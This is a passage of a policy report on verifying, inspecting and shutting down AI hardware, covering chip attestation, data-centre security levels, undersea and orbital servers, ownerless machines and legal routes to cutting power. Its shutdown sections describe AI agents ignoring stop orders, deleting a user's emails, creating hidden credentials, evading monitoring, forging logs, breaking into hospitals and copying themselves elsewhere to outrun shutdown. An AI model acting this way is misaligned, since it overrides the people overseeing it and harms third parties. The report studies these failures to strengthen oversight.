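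6. The weights stay encrypted in the server's ordinary memory. The chip decrypts them inside its protected area, does the work, and encrypts the results before sending them out.

An inspector beside the rack could measure the server's power use, but a probe on its cables would pick up only encrypted data. Seizing the server wouldn't expose the weights either, because the owner keeps the decryption key elsewhere and the chip holds a working copy only while it runs.

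Attestation can nevertheless prove some claims to an inspector who never enters the building. Suppose a government institute has tested a model for dangerous abilities, and the developer says it now serves the same model to the public. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the chips to confirm that the code and weights are the same in both cases. The institute would record fingerprints of the code and weights during the test and later compare them with fingerprints from the chips serving the public. If they matched, the institute would know that those chips were running the model it had tested, without ever seeing the weights.

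This method works only for chips that send attestations, so a developer could run a different model on a rack that sends none. A program's fingerprint also doesn't show what the program does, so someone the inspectors trust has to read the code at least once.

A more serious problem is that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers that expect attacks by the most capable states. A cloud customer worried about malicious software may find that acceptable, but an inspector has to consider that the owner might cheat, and the owner can spend months working on the machine in a laboratory. The draft adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's ordinary processor for protection, so an attacker who defeated that processor might also get past the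 GPU's defences.

### Fewer people inside, or more

An inspector needs much of what a thief would want, including time near the equipment and a chance to read the code. Rules against theft therefore tend to keep inspectors out too. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they studied.

RAND's report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. The top three restrict who and what may come near the hardware.

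| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the rules | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Guards or locks at all times; searches for unauthorised devices | Needs approval for cameras and sensors |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A log of every entry; no devices near the weights; no access for third parties | Is a third party |
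| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone; weights in storage on a completely isolated network | Can't question isolated chips remotely |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted on cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

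Inspectors could noticeably increase the number of people with access. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, so keeping two on duty takes about ten. At a site that had limited access to 30 employees, ten inspectors would increase the total by a third. However, an inspector who counts chips needs to enter the hall but doesn't need access to the model weights.

An inspector in the hall could learn valuable secrets without copying a file. RAND notes that the ideas behind a model, such as an efficient training method, can leak through conversations or a visible screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing this knowledge so that each person learns only a part.

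Security rules can also interfere with inspectors' instruments. The draft SL5 standard requires shielding that keeps radio signals from escaping, and power equipment that stops outsiders from using the electricity supply to work out what the chips are doing. But some inspection proposals depend on taking such measurements. Inspectors would have to install their sensors inside the shielding, and the operator would have to be sure that the sensors weren't also recording secrets for a foreign intelligence service.

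### Ways to let inspectors in

Sealed sites could admit inspectors under managed access by adapting a procedure already in the draft SL5 standard. Under that procedure, anyone without the highest clearance, including an equipment supplier, needs a continuous escort, and the site must log everything the visitor does. If a site can admit a technician to repair a cooling pump on these terms, it can probably admit an inspector to check serial numbers. The inspector would still need the right to choose which racks to see, because otherwise the escort could avoid the racks most relevant to the inspection.

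Vetted inspectors could instead work at the site permanently. They would learn its routines and might notice an unusual delivery that a visitor would miss. Deciding who vets them is difficult. Under the draft standard, the highest clearance involves interviews with the candidate and their references, intensive monitoring, and restrictions on later jobs. A developer that ran this process could reject inspectors for being too thorough, so a law would have to limit the grounds for refusal. A government might also refuse to let a rival question its inspectors' friends. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is enough even for a company's own staff, and suggest that governments may have to help.

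The parties could also take the evidence to a neutral data centre, like the one in the sampling procedure, or to a small group of chips that both sides can physically guard, as Baker and colleagues propose. This would keep inspectors away from the original site, but the neutral facility would need the weights to repeat any of the work. It would hold secrets from both sides and be a prime target for spies. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others, so the neutral facility would have to be at least as secure as the sites it was checking.

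An escorted visit is probably enough for counting chips. A neutral facility is worth the extra risk only if inspectors need to repeat the computation.

Some security measures also make oversight easier. The draft standard would keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves with a physical limit on how much data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out. Such a limit would slow a thief and also make it hard to spread a training run across several sites. Lisa Thiergart, the draft's first-listed author, also co-wrote the proposal to let inspectors use slow links for this second purpose. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and badly hinder legitimate work.

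The same limit could stop a model from copying itself to another site. The draft treats an AI model that tries to escape as a kind of insider threat, although this version has no measures specifically for that threat. If the limit worked, people shutting the model down could be more confident that no copy was running elsewhere.

### Servers on the seabed

Undersea data centres put hardware where people can't easily reach it. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a steel tube full of servers 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in a trial called Project Natick. The company had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, and nobody touched the servers for 25 months.

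Six of the 855 underwater servers broke (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in an ordinary data centre on land, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. (Microsoft gives the number under water as 864.) The failure rate under water was about an eighth of the rate on land. Few servers failed in either group, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The trial can't show what caused the gap, because the tube had a different atmosphere, a steadier temperature and no people to bump into the equipment.

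People have little reason to open a site that rarely needs repairs. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a site about once every five years and to switch off any that failed earlier. Retrieving the tube from the sea took a full day and required unusually calm water, a barge, winches and robots. Workers then trucked it to a yard in northern Scotland, where they unbolted one end and slid out the racks.

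Inspectors could not make a surprise visit to GPUs sealed in an underwater tube. But the owner would need a barge to add or remove a GPU, and a satellite or a passing ship might spot the barge. Inspectors who counted the chips before the tube went into the water could therefore rely on their count for much longer than they could at a building with a loading dock.

Microsoft has ended the project and told DCD that it isn't building undersea data centres anywhere. China, by contrast, opened its first commercial one off Hainan in 2023, according to ETV Bharat's *World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacentre Starts Operations In China* (2026). A larger site off Shanghai's Lingang district began full commercial operations in May 2026. Canakci's *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (2026) puts it about 10 kilometres offshore, with a capacity of 24 megawatts supplied by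 offshore wind turbines.

*China's "World's First" Underwater Data Centre Begins Operations* reports that the Lingang site holds nearly 2,000 servers, including GPU clusters that belong to China Telecom and the company LinkWise. If every server held eight GPUs, the site would have almost 16,000, about as many H100s as its electricity supply could support. The real number is probably lower, since the reports don't describe all the servers as GPU machines. Reports of the site's depth range from 10 to 35 metres.

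An outside analyst would have trouble doing better, because the site releases its heat into the sea and has no chillers to count. The analyst could see the wind turbines but not how much of their electricity goes to the servers. Inspectors would need China's permission to check, as they would for a building in Shanghai, because the site is well within the 22 kilometres of territorial sea that a country can claim. Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume* adds that parts are so much harder to replace under water that operators have to depend on sealed modules and remote monitoring. Inspectors might have to rely on the same monitoring, and they would need a way to check that the operator hadn't altered it.

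An undersea site could be easier to shut down than one on land. A sealed pod has no air for a diesel engine, so any generator would have to be on shore or on a platform and send power through a cable. If Chinese officials cut every power cable to the pod, the servers would stop once any batteries ran out. Cutting the data cable would isolate the servers immediately, since radio signals barely travel through seawater. However, the Lingang site can reportedly share work with data centres on land, so officials would also have to check whether the AI system was running there.

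### Servers in orbit

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites as orbital data centres, under a plan the company calls Starmind. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, the satellites would fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, each with solar panels generating up to 250 kilowatts. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* confirms the limit of one million. The satellites are still only planned, and SpaceX will lose the authorisation if it isn't operating the first one by 25 November 2033.

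A 250-kilowatt satellite could power roughly two of the 72-GPU racks described at the start of the report, so matching a 100,000-GPU campus would take about 700 satellites. Training a model across them would require extremely fast links between satellites, but each satellite could independently run a finished model small enough for one or two racks.

The satellites would be easy to find. Each would be more than 70 metres across when unfolded, and governments and companies already track objects in orbit. New Atlas notes that the plan avoids local zoning and permit disputes on Earth. Those disputes produce many of the documents that help outsiders learn about data centres, although the FCC's licence would provide different ones.

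Inspectors would have to do most of their work before launch. They could count the chips, check the wiring, and seal the computer modules at the factory. Secretly changing the hardware after launch would be very hard, so the count would probably stay accurate until the satellite stopped working. The operator could still send up new software by radio. Inspectors would depend on attestation to check for that, and they couldn't visit if the result looked suspicious. Physical attacks on the chip, which commercial designs don't try to resist, would be almost impossible in orbit, so an owner who wanted to extract the chip's key would have to do it before launch.

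Other countries have little legal basis for inspecting a data centre in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The treaty does let countries visit each other's installations, with reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It gives China no such right over an American data centre on a satellite, even one passing 600 kilometres above Beijing.

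A satellite runs on solar power, so officials couldn't shut it down by cutting a power line or blocking fuel deliveries. If the United States had registered the satellite, American officials could order SpaceX to switch off its computers by radio. This would work only if SpaceX obeyed and the satellite still accepted the company's commands. Officials could also have SpaceX's other satellites and ground stations refuse the satellite's signals. The chips might continue computing, but the AI system could no longer send instructions or copies of itself through that network. If all else failed, a government could destroy a satellite with a missile, but destroying hundreds would fill their orbits with debris.

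### What an unbroken seal can prove

Inspectors can also use seals to avoid recounting chips. Suppose they count all 60,000 chips at a site and then seal the 833 racks that hold them. On the next visit, they would have to check only the seals to know that nobody had removed a chip.

Repairs would complicate this, because replacing a failed chip would mean breaking a seal. At the replacement rate in the supercomputer study that Avellar cites, 0.45% a year, about five chips would fail each week. The operator could wait for an inspector each time, or leave the broken chips in place, as Microsoft did with its servers. If it left them, the site would lose a little over 2% of its chips in five years. An operator might accept that loss in return for fewer visits, but cables, pumps and power supplies also fail, and some of those repairs would be urgent.

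Seals are much less useful for checking what the chips compute, because an operator can load a different program over the network without touching the rack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that could make this harder. They would serve finished models at SL5, with fixed software and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND designed them to stop foreign states from stealing or altering models, but fixed software would also help an inspector, who could examine it once and later check that its fingerprint had not changed.

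RAND's 2024 report said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The 2026 report says that these data centres could be built with proven technology, but this claim is narrower because it covers only serving models. RAND also acknowledges that fixed software and limited connections would make the buildings unsuitable for many purposes, and recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

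The case for seals is fairly strong when inspectors have already been inside, because an unbroken seal is then good evidence that the hardware is still the same. Inspectors would have to make the seals themselves, or at least be able to recognise a forgery, because an owner who supplied the seals could keep spares. If the owner sealed the site before anyone inspected it, inspectors would have no earlier record to compare it with, and an intact seal would not show whether the owner's declaration was true.

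## Unmanaged hardware: systems with no responsible keeper

Unmanaged hardware is running hardware for which nobody takes effective responsibility, whether or not it is locked. The abandoned server room and the forgotten home server from the last section are examples. An order to switch off such hardware may reach nobody, and Colgan and colleagues list an unreachable operator among the reasons an attempt to shut down a site could fail.

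### What is missing

A well-run server has an owner who knows it is running, an operator who watches what it does, and someone who will act on an order about it. The machine can keep working when any of them is missing, because it needs only electricity and money in a bank account to pay the bill.

A company that buys a competitor may unknowingly acquire a rack that appears in no inventory. A university server may go unwatched after the student who set it up graduates, although the computing department would switch it off if asked. When a start-up collapses, its landlord may know that the servers are still running but be unable to reach anyone with a password. Control depends most on being able to reach someone who can shut the machine down, which even a careless owner can do when asked.

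Hidden hardware differs from unmanaged hardware because it has a keeper who conceals it. An owner with 5,000 undeclared GPUs in a warehouse knows where they are and probably watches them closely. The threat of prison might persuade that owner to declare them, or an employee might report them. Neither is likely to help with a server that everyone has forgotten. But a forgotten server has no owner to move it or doctor its logs before inspectors arrive. The two can look the same from outside, since neither is on any list and letters about both go unanswered, so officials who get no reply shouldn't assume that somebody is hiding something.

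### Servers that did nothing

Some of the evidence on neglected machines predates the AI boom. *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) covered about 4,000 company servers at five facilities. *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) added seven facilities and revisited four of the original five. Koomey and Taylor called a server comatose if it had shown no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months.

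| Sample | Year of data | Comatose servers |
|---|---|---|
| Original five facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Both samples combined | 2014 and 2015 | 25% |
| Four of the original five, before managers acted | 2014 | 34% |
| The same four, after managers acted | 2015 | 8% |

The data came from TSO Logic, a company whose software finds idle servers, so the facilities were not a random sample. Koomey and Taylor advise caution about precise figures. It's also unclear whether the measurements ran around the clock. Their report divides the six months into 5,760 quarter-hours, which add up to only 60 full days, or eight hours a day for six months. If the software recorded only working hours, a server that made backups at night might have looked comatose.

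The drop from 34% to 8% suggests that most of these servers had owners who could deal with them but hadn't known they were idle. A list of idle machines was enough to get managers to act, which is encouraging for efforts to improve company inventories.

About 30% of the virtual machines in the 2015 data were comatose too. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. A technician may therefore maintain a server while nobody is responsible for some of the systems running on it.

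We can't estimate from these studies how many AI systems lack a keeper. They cover ordinary company servers from a decade ago and count only idle machines. A forgotten server running an AI agent that sent emails would have counted as active. AI servers are also expensive, so owners have more reason to notice idle ones, though this reason weakens as the chips age and lose value.

### Model servers open to the internet

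A more recent survey looked at machines that do run AI models. Ollama is a free program that lets people run language models on their own hardware. Normally it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes how its security researchers worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for machines opened this way. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the machines were in China.

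The researchers scanned for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million replies from 175,108 different hosts (machines that answer at an internet address) in 130 countries. The replies also showed which models a host offered and whether they could use tools, such as running code or calling other programs, and nearly half could.

The number of hosts counted as outside managed data centres depends on how the networks are classified. By type of network, 56% of the hosts, or about 98,000, were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When SentinelLABS grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, telecom and residential networks had 32%, or about 56,000, and the largest cloud companies had the same share. Neither telecom figure counts only home computers, since small businesses also buy internet access from telecom companies.

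Most of the hosts appeared only intermittently. 36% were seen just once, while 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for 76% of the observations. If the survey identified hosts by internet address, as scans usually do, it also counted a home computer as a new host each time its address changed. The 23,000 persistent hosts are therefore a better guide than the total to how much computing is reliably available to strangers.

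SentinelLABS uses "unmanaged" to mean that these machines operate outside the monitoring and safety controls that big AI platforms apply. Many probably still have an owner who uses them every day and got one setting wrong. Others may be open on purpose. A scan can show that a machine replies, but not whether anybody is watching it or would obey an order.

The researchers could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and they conclude that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. This probably misstates the problem, because investigators may still be able to find the owner of an unclassified network, while a host on a well-known home internet provider is anonymous to everyone except the provider. The provider knows only who pays for the connection, and in a shared house that may not be the person who installed Ollama.

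The survey also missed every machine that runs different software or accepts no outside connections, so it would not include a company's forgotten AI server behind a firewall.

Most of these hosts are small. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and most of the models were compressed to about four bits per parameter. At that compression, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up around 7 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. The one-terabyte model in earlier examples is more than 140 times as large, too large for a home computer like that. But criminals or an AI agent could still use the hosts to write spam or phishing messages while the owners paid for the electricity.

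If a host is on a rented cloud server, the cloud company can suspend the customer's account. No cloud company can do this for a computer in a house, and a security team that finds one usually has no contract with its owner and no legal authority over it.

### The tenant who doesn't answer

A missing keeper is especially awkward in colocation, because the landlord can reach the hardware but may not have the right to act. Suppose a small firm owns four servers in a rented rack and uses them to run an AI assistant that sorts patients' messages for several clinics. The firm stops paying rent and doesn't answer calls or letters, while the rack still draws 40 kilowatts. The landlord has the keys but no passwords for the servers, which hold the clinics' data.

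Carpathia, a hosting company in Virginia, had leased 1,103 servers to the file-sharing site Megaupload when American authorities charged Megaupload with crimes in 2012. The authorities searched the servers, copied some of the data, and eight days later told Carpathia that the machines were its responsibility. Perry (2012), in *Company*, reported that the servers held the data of up to 66 million users.

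Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) explains that the company owned the servers but could not log in to them. The only thing it could do with the data was delete all of it. Normally it would have wiped the machines and leased them to someone else, but too many people had an interest in what was on them:

- Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and offered to take over the servers.
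- The government said it didn't need the data, but objected to Megaupload having the servers and refused to take them itself.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted innocent users to get their files back.
- The film studios' association wanted the data kept as evidence for its own lawsuits, and also objected to handing it over.

Keeping the servers powered and connected cost Carpathia about $9,000 a day. According to the EFF, the government had told the company it could delete everything. But TorrentFreak (2012) reported that Carpathia refused without guidance from the court, because those who had wanted the data might later hold it responsible.

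The judge told the parties to negotiate, but they never agreed. QTS, a data-centre company, took on the problem when it bought Carpathia in 2015. QTS complained in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) that storage was costing $5,760 a month and that nobody had used the servers in litigation for more than three years. The servers were still in storage in 2017, powered off, according to Slashdot's *Five Years Later, Legal Megaupload Data Is Still Trapped On Dead Servers*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

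Megaupload had lawyers who answered letters, so it was easier to deal with than a tenant who has vanished. Carpathia also owned its servers. In ordinary colocation the tenant owns them, and the landlord may have no right to wipe or reuse them unless the contract or local law provides one. For the rack that serves the clinics, the positions are roughly these:

| Party | What it can do | What it risks if the rack goes off |
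|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Enter the room, measure power and network traffic, and disconnect the rack if the contract allows it | Claims from the tenant or the clinics for lost service or data |
| Clinics | Stop using the assistant, and ask the landlord or a court to preserve their data | Losing records of which they have no other copy |
| Model's developer | End the firm's licence | Very little, since it has no access to the servers |
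| Police or a regulator | Disconnect or seize the rack, given a warrant or another legal power | Losing evidence held in memory, and disrupting the clinics |

The landlord's risk also depends on which cable they unplug. As in the police search of the Virginia rack, the landlord should usually unplug the network cable first, because the servers' memory survives and the cable can be plugged back in a minute later. If the landlord cuts the power and the disks are encrypted, the servers may not restart properly without the tenant's password. The clinics lose their service either way, so it would be sensible to warn them first if the landlord can identify them.

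### Bankruptcy

If the firm goes bankrupt in the United States, its servers become part of the bankruptcy estate, the property from which creditors hope to be paid. A trustee takes control of the estate in a liquidation, while the firm's managers usually stay in charge in a reorganisation. Either way, the landlord again has someone to contact about the servers. If the firm disappears without filing for bankruptcy, there is no trustee, although creditors can sometimes file a bankruptcy petition themselves.

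Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the filing also triggers an automatic stay, which restricts creditors' efforts to collect. The landlord may not seize the servers, enforce a lien on them or pursue the unpaid rent without the court's permission. Because the stay covers any act "to exercise control over property of the estate", a landlord who shuts off the servers to put pressure on the firm could be breaking the law. An exception lets a landlord recover commercial premises once the lease's agreed term has ended, but a colocation contract may not count as a lease of premises.

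The stay restricts regulators much less, and it doesn't stop criminal cases. A government body can still bring or continue proceedings to enforce its "police and regulatory power", even when this means controlling the estate's property, but it can't use this exception to collect a money judgment. A regulator with the legal power to order an unsafe AI system shut down could therefore enforce the order against a bankrupt firm, but would have to wait with other creditors to collect any fine.

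The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*, an archived manual for government lawyers, describes two main tests courts use to decide whether the exception applies. Under one, courts consider whether the agency is protecting the public or its own finances. Under the other, they consider whether the case serves public policy or settles a private dispute. The harm need not be imminent, and the exception can apply even if the company has stopped trading. It could therefore cover an AI system that is still running after its owner has closed.

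The exception has limits. According to a statement from the law's drafting history, reproduced by CustomsMobile, it should be read narrowly, with a focus on public health and safety, though courts in the manual's cases also applied it to areas such as employment discrimination. In some cases the manual lists, bankruptcy judges used a separate power to halt agency proceedings that would have interfered too much with a reorganisation. The exception also preserves only the powers an agency already has, so bankruptcy doesn't create a power to order an AI system shut down if no other law provides one.

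The statute also exempts organisations that enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI treaty created a similar body of inspectors, Congress might have to exempt it too, or a bankrupt data centre could use the stay against its inspectors.

### How a trustee can leave servers ownerless in practice

A trustee wants to sell the servers. Recent GPUs are valuable, and a buyer without the passwords would probably wipe the disks, removing that copy of the model. Older machines may be worth less than it costs to store them and deal with the clinics' data. In that case, *11 USC 554* lets the trustee abandon property that is burdensome or nearly worthless, after notice and a hearing.

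Abandoned property goes back to the debtor, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Here that is a company with no staff, no money and perhaps no address. The company would own the servers on paper, but if they were still plugged in, nobody would be responsible for them in practice. The hearing at least gives the landlord, the clinics and any regulator a chance to object.

In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property. Quanta Resources had processed waste oil at sites in New York and New Jersey before it went bankrupt. The Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of state laws reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

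This rule is harder to apply to a rack of servers than to a site full of waste oil. A regulator would need both a public safety law that covers AI systems and evidence of a specific danger, such as an agent that was still breaking into hospital networks. A general worry about unattended AI would probably not be enough. A law that required owners to shut down certain systems before giving them up would make the regulator's case much stronger.

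### Registers, named keepers and closure duties

Governments could try to keep hardware from becoming unmanaged by keeping a register of sites, requiring a named person to be responsible for each system, or making owners that close hand over or shut down their machines.

A register works best for large, permanent sites. If it covered data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, like the reporting rule considered earlier, it would list most sizeable colocation buildings but wouldn't list the clinics' 40-kilowatt rack separately. An official would find the landlord's name but would still have to ask about the tenant. Lowering the threshold to a single server would include the rack, but entries would quickly go out of date, and nobody would register a machine they had forgotten.

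The landlord could deal with the rack more directly by refusing to power any rack without the name and telephone number of a responsible person, and by ringing the number every few months. If nobody replied within, say, a week, the landlord would know about the problem long before an emergency. Cloud companies could do the same for rented servers. The method fails when nobody can insist on a name. The owner of a home computer is easy to name in principle, but may not know that it is answering strangers' requests.

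A closure duty would work for firms that wind down in an orderly way or have a trustee to do it for them. If a firm simply vanishes, the law would have to give the duty to someone else, most likely the landlord. The law could let the landlord disconnect the network after a fixed notice period, and protect a landlord who did so in good faith from being sued.

| Remedy | Where it works best | Small systems it would miss |
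|---|---|---|
| Register of sites | Large data centres | Single racks in shared buildings; office and home servers |
| Named responsible person | Colocation racks and rented cloud servers | Home machines; servers whose named person has left, until somebody checks |
| Duty to hand over or shut down | Firms with managers or a trustee | Machines missing from the firm's inventory; servers of private individuals |

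Someone also has to pay for keeping the data until its owners can collect it. The storage bill QTS reported comes to about $5 per server per month, or $190 over three years, which a landlord could collect as a deposit when the tenant moves in. Carpathia paid $9,000 a day to keep the same servers running, and at that rate the deposit would last 23 days. A closure rule would therefore be much cheaper if it let the landlord switch the servers off and store them, but any encrypted disks might then be permanently unreadable.

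None of these rules would do much about the machines in people's homes. Changing the software might help more. Ollama's developers could make the program require a password whenever somebody opens it to the internet. That would make it harder for strangers to use a forgotten machine, though it would still be running with nobody in charge of it.

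## Shutdown: stopping a system through its hardware

A landlord can wait a week for a tenant to call back about an abandoned rack, but people may have only hours to stop an AI agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems. The best method depends on exactly what they want to stop.

### Process, model, facility and every copy

The smallest thing anyone can shut down is a process, which is one running program. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, saw her own agent start mass-deleting her emails. She told it several times to stop, but it continued until she shut it down herself. Stopping one agent this way doesn't affect anyone else using the same model.

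To shut down a model, a company has to stop running it for all users. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, reports that a US Commerce Department export-control directive issued on 12 June 2026 caused Anthropic's two most powerful models to go offline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary, so Anthropic evidently kept the weights.

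Shutting down a facility stops every computer in it, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the AI system. To stop every copy of a model, people have to find each set of weights that somebody could still run.

| What stops | Usual method | What could bring the system back |
|---|---|---|
| One process | End the program or block its account | Anyone who can start the program again |
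| A model at one company | Stop answering requests to it | The company, or anyone else who has the weights |
| A facility | Switch off the building or cut its power | Electricity |
| Every copy | Find and stop each one | A copy that nobody found |

Cutting the power shuts down a facility only once its batteries and generators have also stopped. This ends every process in the building, but the model's weights survive because disks keep their contents without electricity. A training run loses only the work done since the developer last saved a copy. If the servers start their programs automatically, the AI system could be running again soon after the power returns, so somebody should unplug the network cables before restoring it. The power cut does not stop copies of the model running in other buildings.

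### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

In a Brown University paper that appeared on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues describe escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped its deployer's control. They put disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and most expensive response.

They address loss of control, as defined in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues. The term means that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition excludes a criminal's use of AI for fraud and a server crash. In both cases, somebody is responsible for the system, and officials can order that person to act.

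| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection; cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on hardware outside the developer's control |
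| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges; colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is enough to spoil the attempt, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

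Some of these failures have begun to appear. Colgan and colleagues say tests suggest that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and they report that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. A company that cancels every password on its list can therefore still miss one that the agent created for itself.

Shutting down the facility is the first step that acts on hardware. A data-centre operator can switch off a rack or a hall without involving the utility, and can also turn off the backup power. If the operator cooperates, a facility shutdown is therefore more effective than disconnecting the site from the grid. A court could compel a reluctant operator, but getting the order takes time, and the order achieves little if nobody at the company answers.

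Disconnecting the network isolates the chips but leaves them running. To isolate one rack, the colocation operator might only have to unplug two cables. A large campus may have lines from several carriers, and if officials overlook one, the agent can keep working through it.

People can try several of these steps at once. The building's operator could unplug a rack while the developer was still looking for stolen credentials. But cutting grid power makes sense only if everything else has failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why that might happen: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people involved may not agree soon enough that the system is out of control.

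### The agent in the rented rack

In the Brown paper's colocation scenario, a mid-sized firm runs its own adapted version of a licensed model in a rented rack. The scenario shows how an agent could defeat the software controls while its hardware stayed in one place.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of utilities, hospitals and other organizations. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it. The false logs keep the firm from noticing, and the developer doesn't control the adapted model or the servers.

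Suppose an agent runs on one rack that draws 40 kilowatts, in a building that draws 20 megawatts. A utility that cut off the building would disconnect 500 times as much equipment as necessary, while the building's operator could stop the agent by switching off the rack's two power feeds. Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best, and in this scenario there seems to be little reason to choose it unless the operator refuses to help.

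They chose a moderately dangerous system because they think officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law matters more when an agent is doing serious harm but the government still expects to defend its actions in court afterwards.

Colgan and colleagues also set aside systems that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power works only if:

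time to detect the problem + time to issue an order + time to carry it out < time the system needs to start running elsewhere

A one-terabyte model takes about thirteen minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit link. But to run the copy, the agent has to rent or break into a server with enough AI chips. If finding one took a day, people would have about a day to detect the agent and switch off its rack. If the agent had rented a server in advance, they might have thirteen minutes, and if a copy was already running there, they would be too late. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

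This exclusion is reasonable, but it may remove many of the cases that people worry about most. The agent in the scenario has money, a billing account and access to hundreds of organisations, so it seems well placed to find another server. But few hospitals own servers that can run a frontier model, and the firm's network might limit how fast anything can leave. Cutting the power could help if these limits delay the agent, though the delay will probably get shorter as agents improve and AI hardware becomes more common.

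### How soon operators notice

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped its agents before they broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies only when it reviewed its earlier tests, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

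If detection took that long in the colocation scenario, a shutdown order would come too late to stop any system that could start running elsewhere within a week, even if officials had a perfect legal procedure.

Experts disagree about whether to call these incidents loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell does, and said that OpenAI's agents had taken over a big part of the company's own computing infrastructure. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), found that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Russell was describing a company that temporarily lost control of some computers, while the report assessed whether AI systems could escape control in a much more serious way. A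 law that lets officials act on "loss of control" has to specify which meaning applies.

OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that follows the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This could shorten detection from days to seconds, but it would also cause false alarms. If a monitor checked a million agent tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, it would stop 100 harmless tasks. A company could tolerate that if each alarm ended a single process, but not if each one switched off a data centre, so shutting down hardware will probably still have to wait for a human decision.

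### Why cutting the power lawfully takes too long

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently stop an AI system quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. They identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding the system's hardware, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply.

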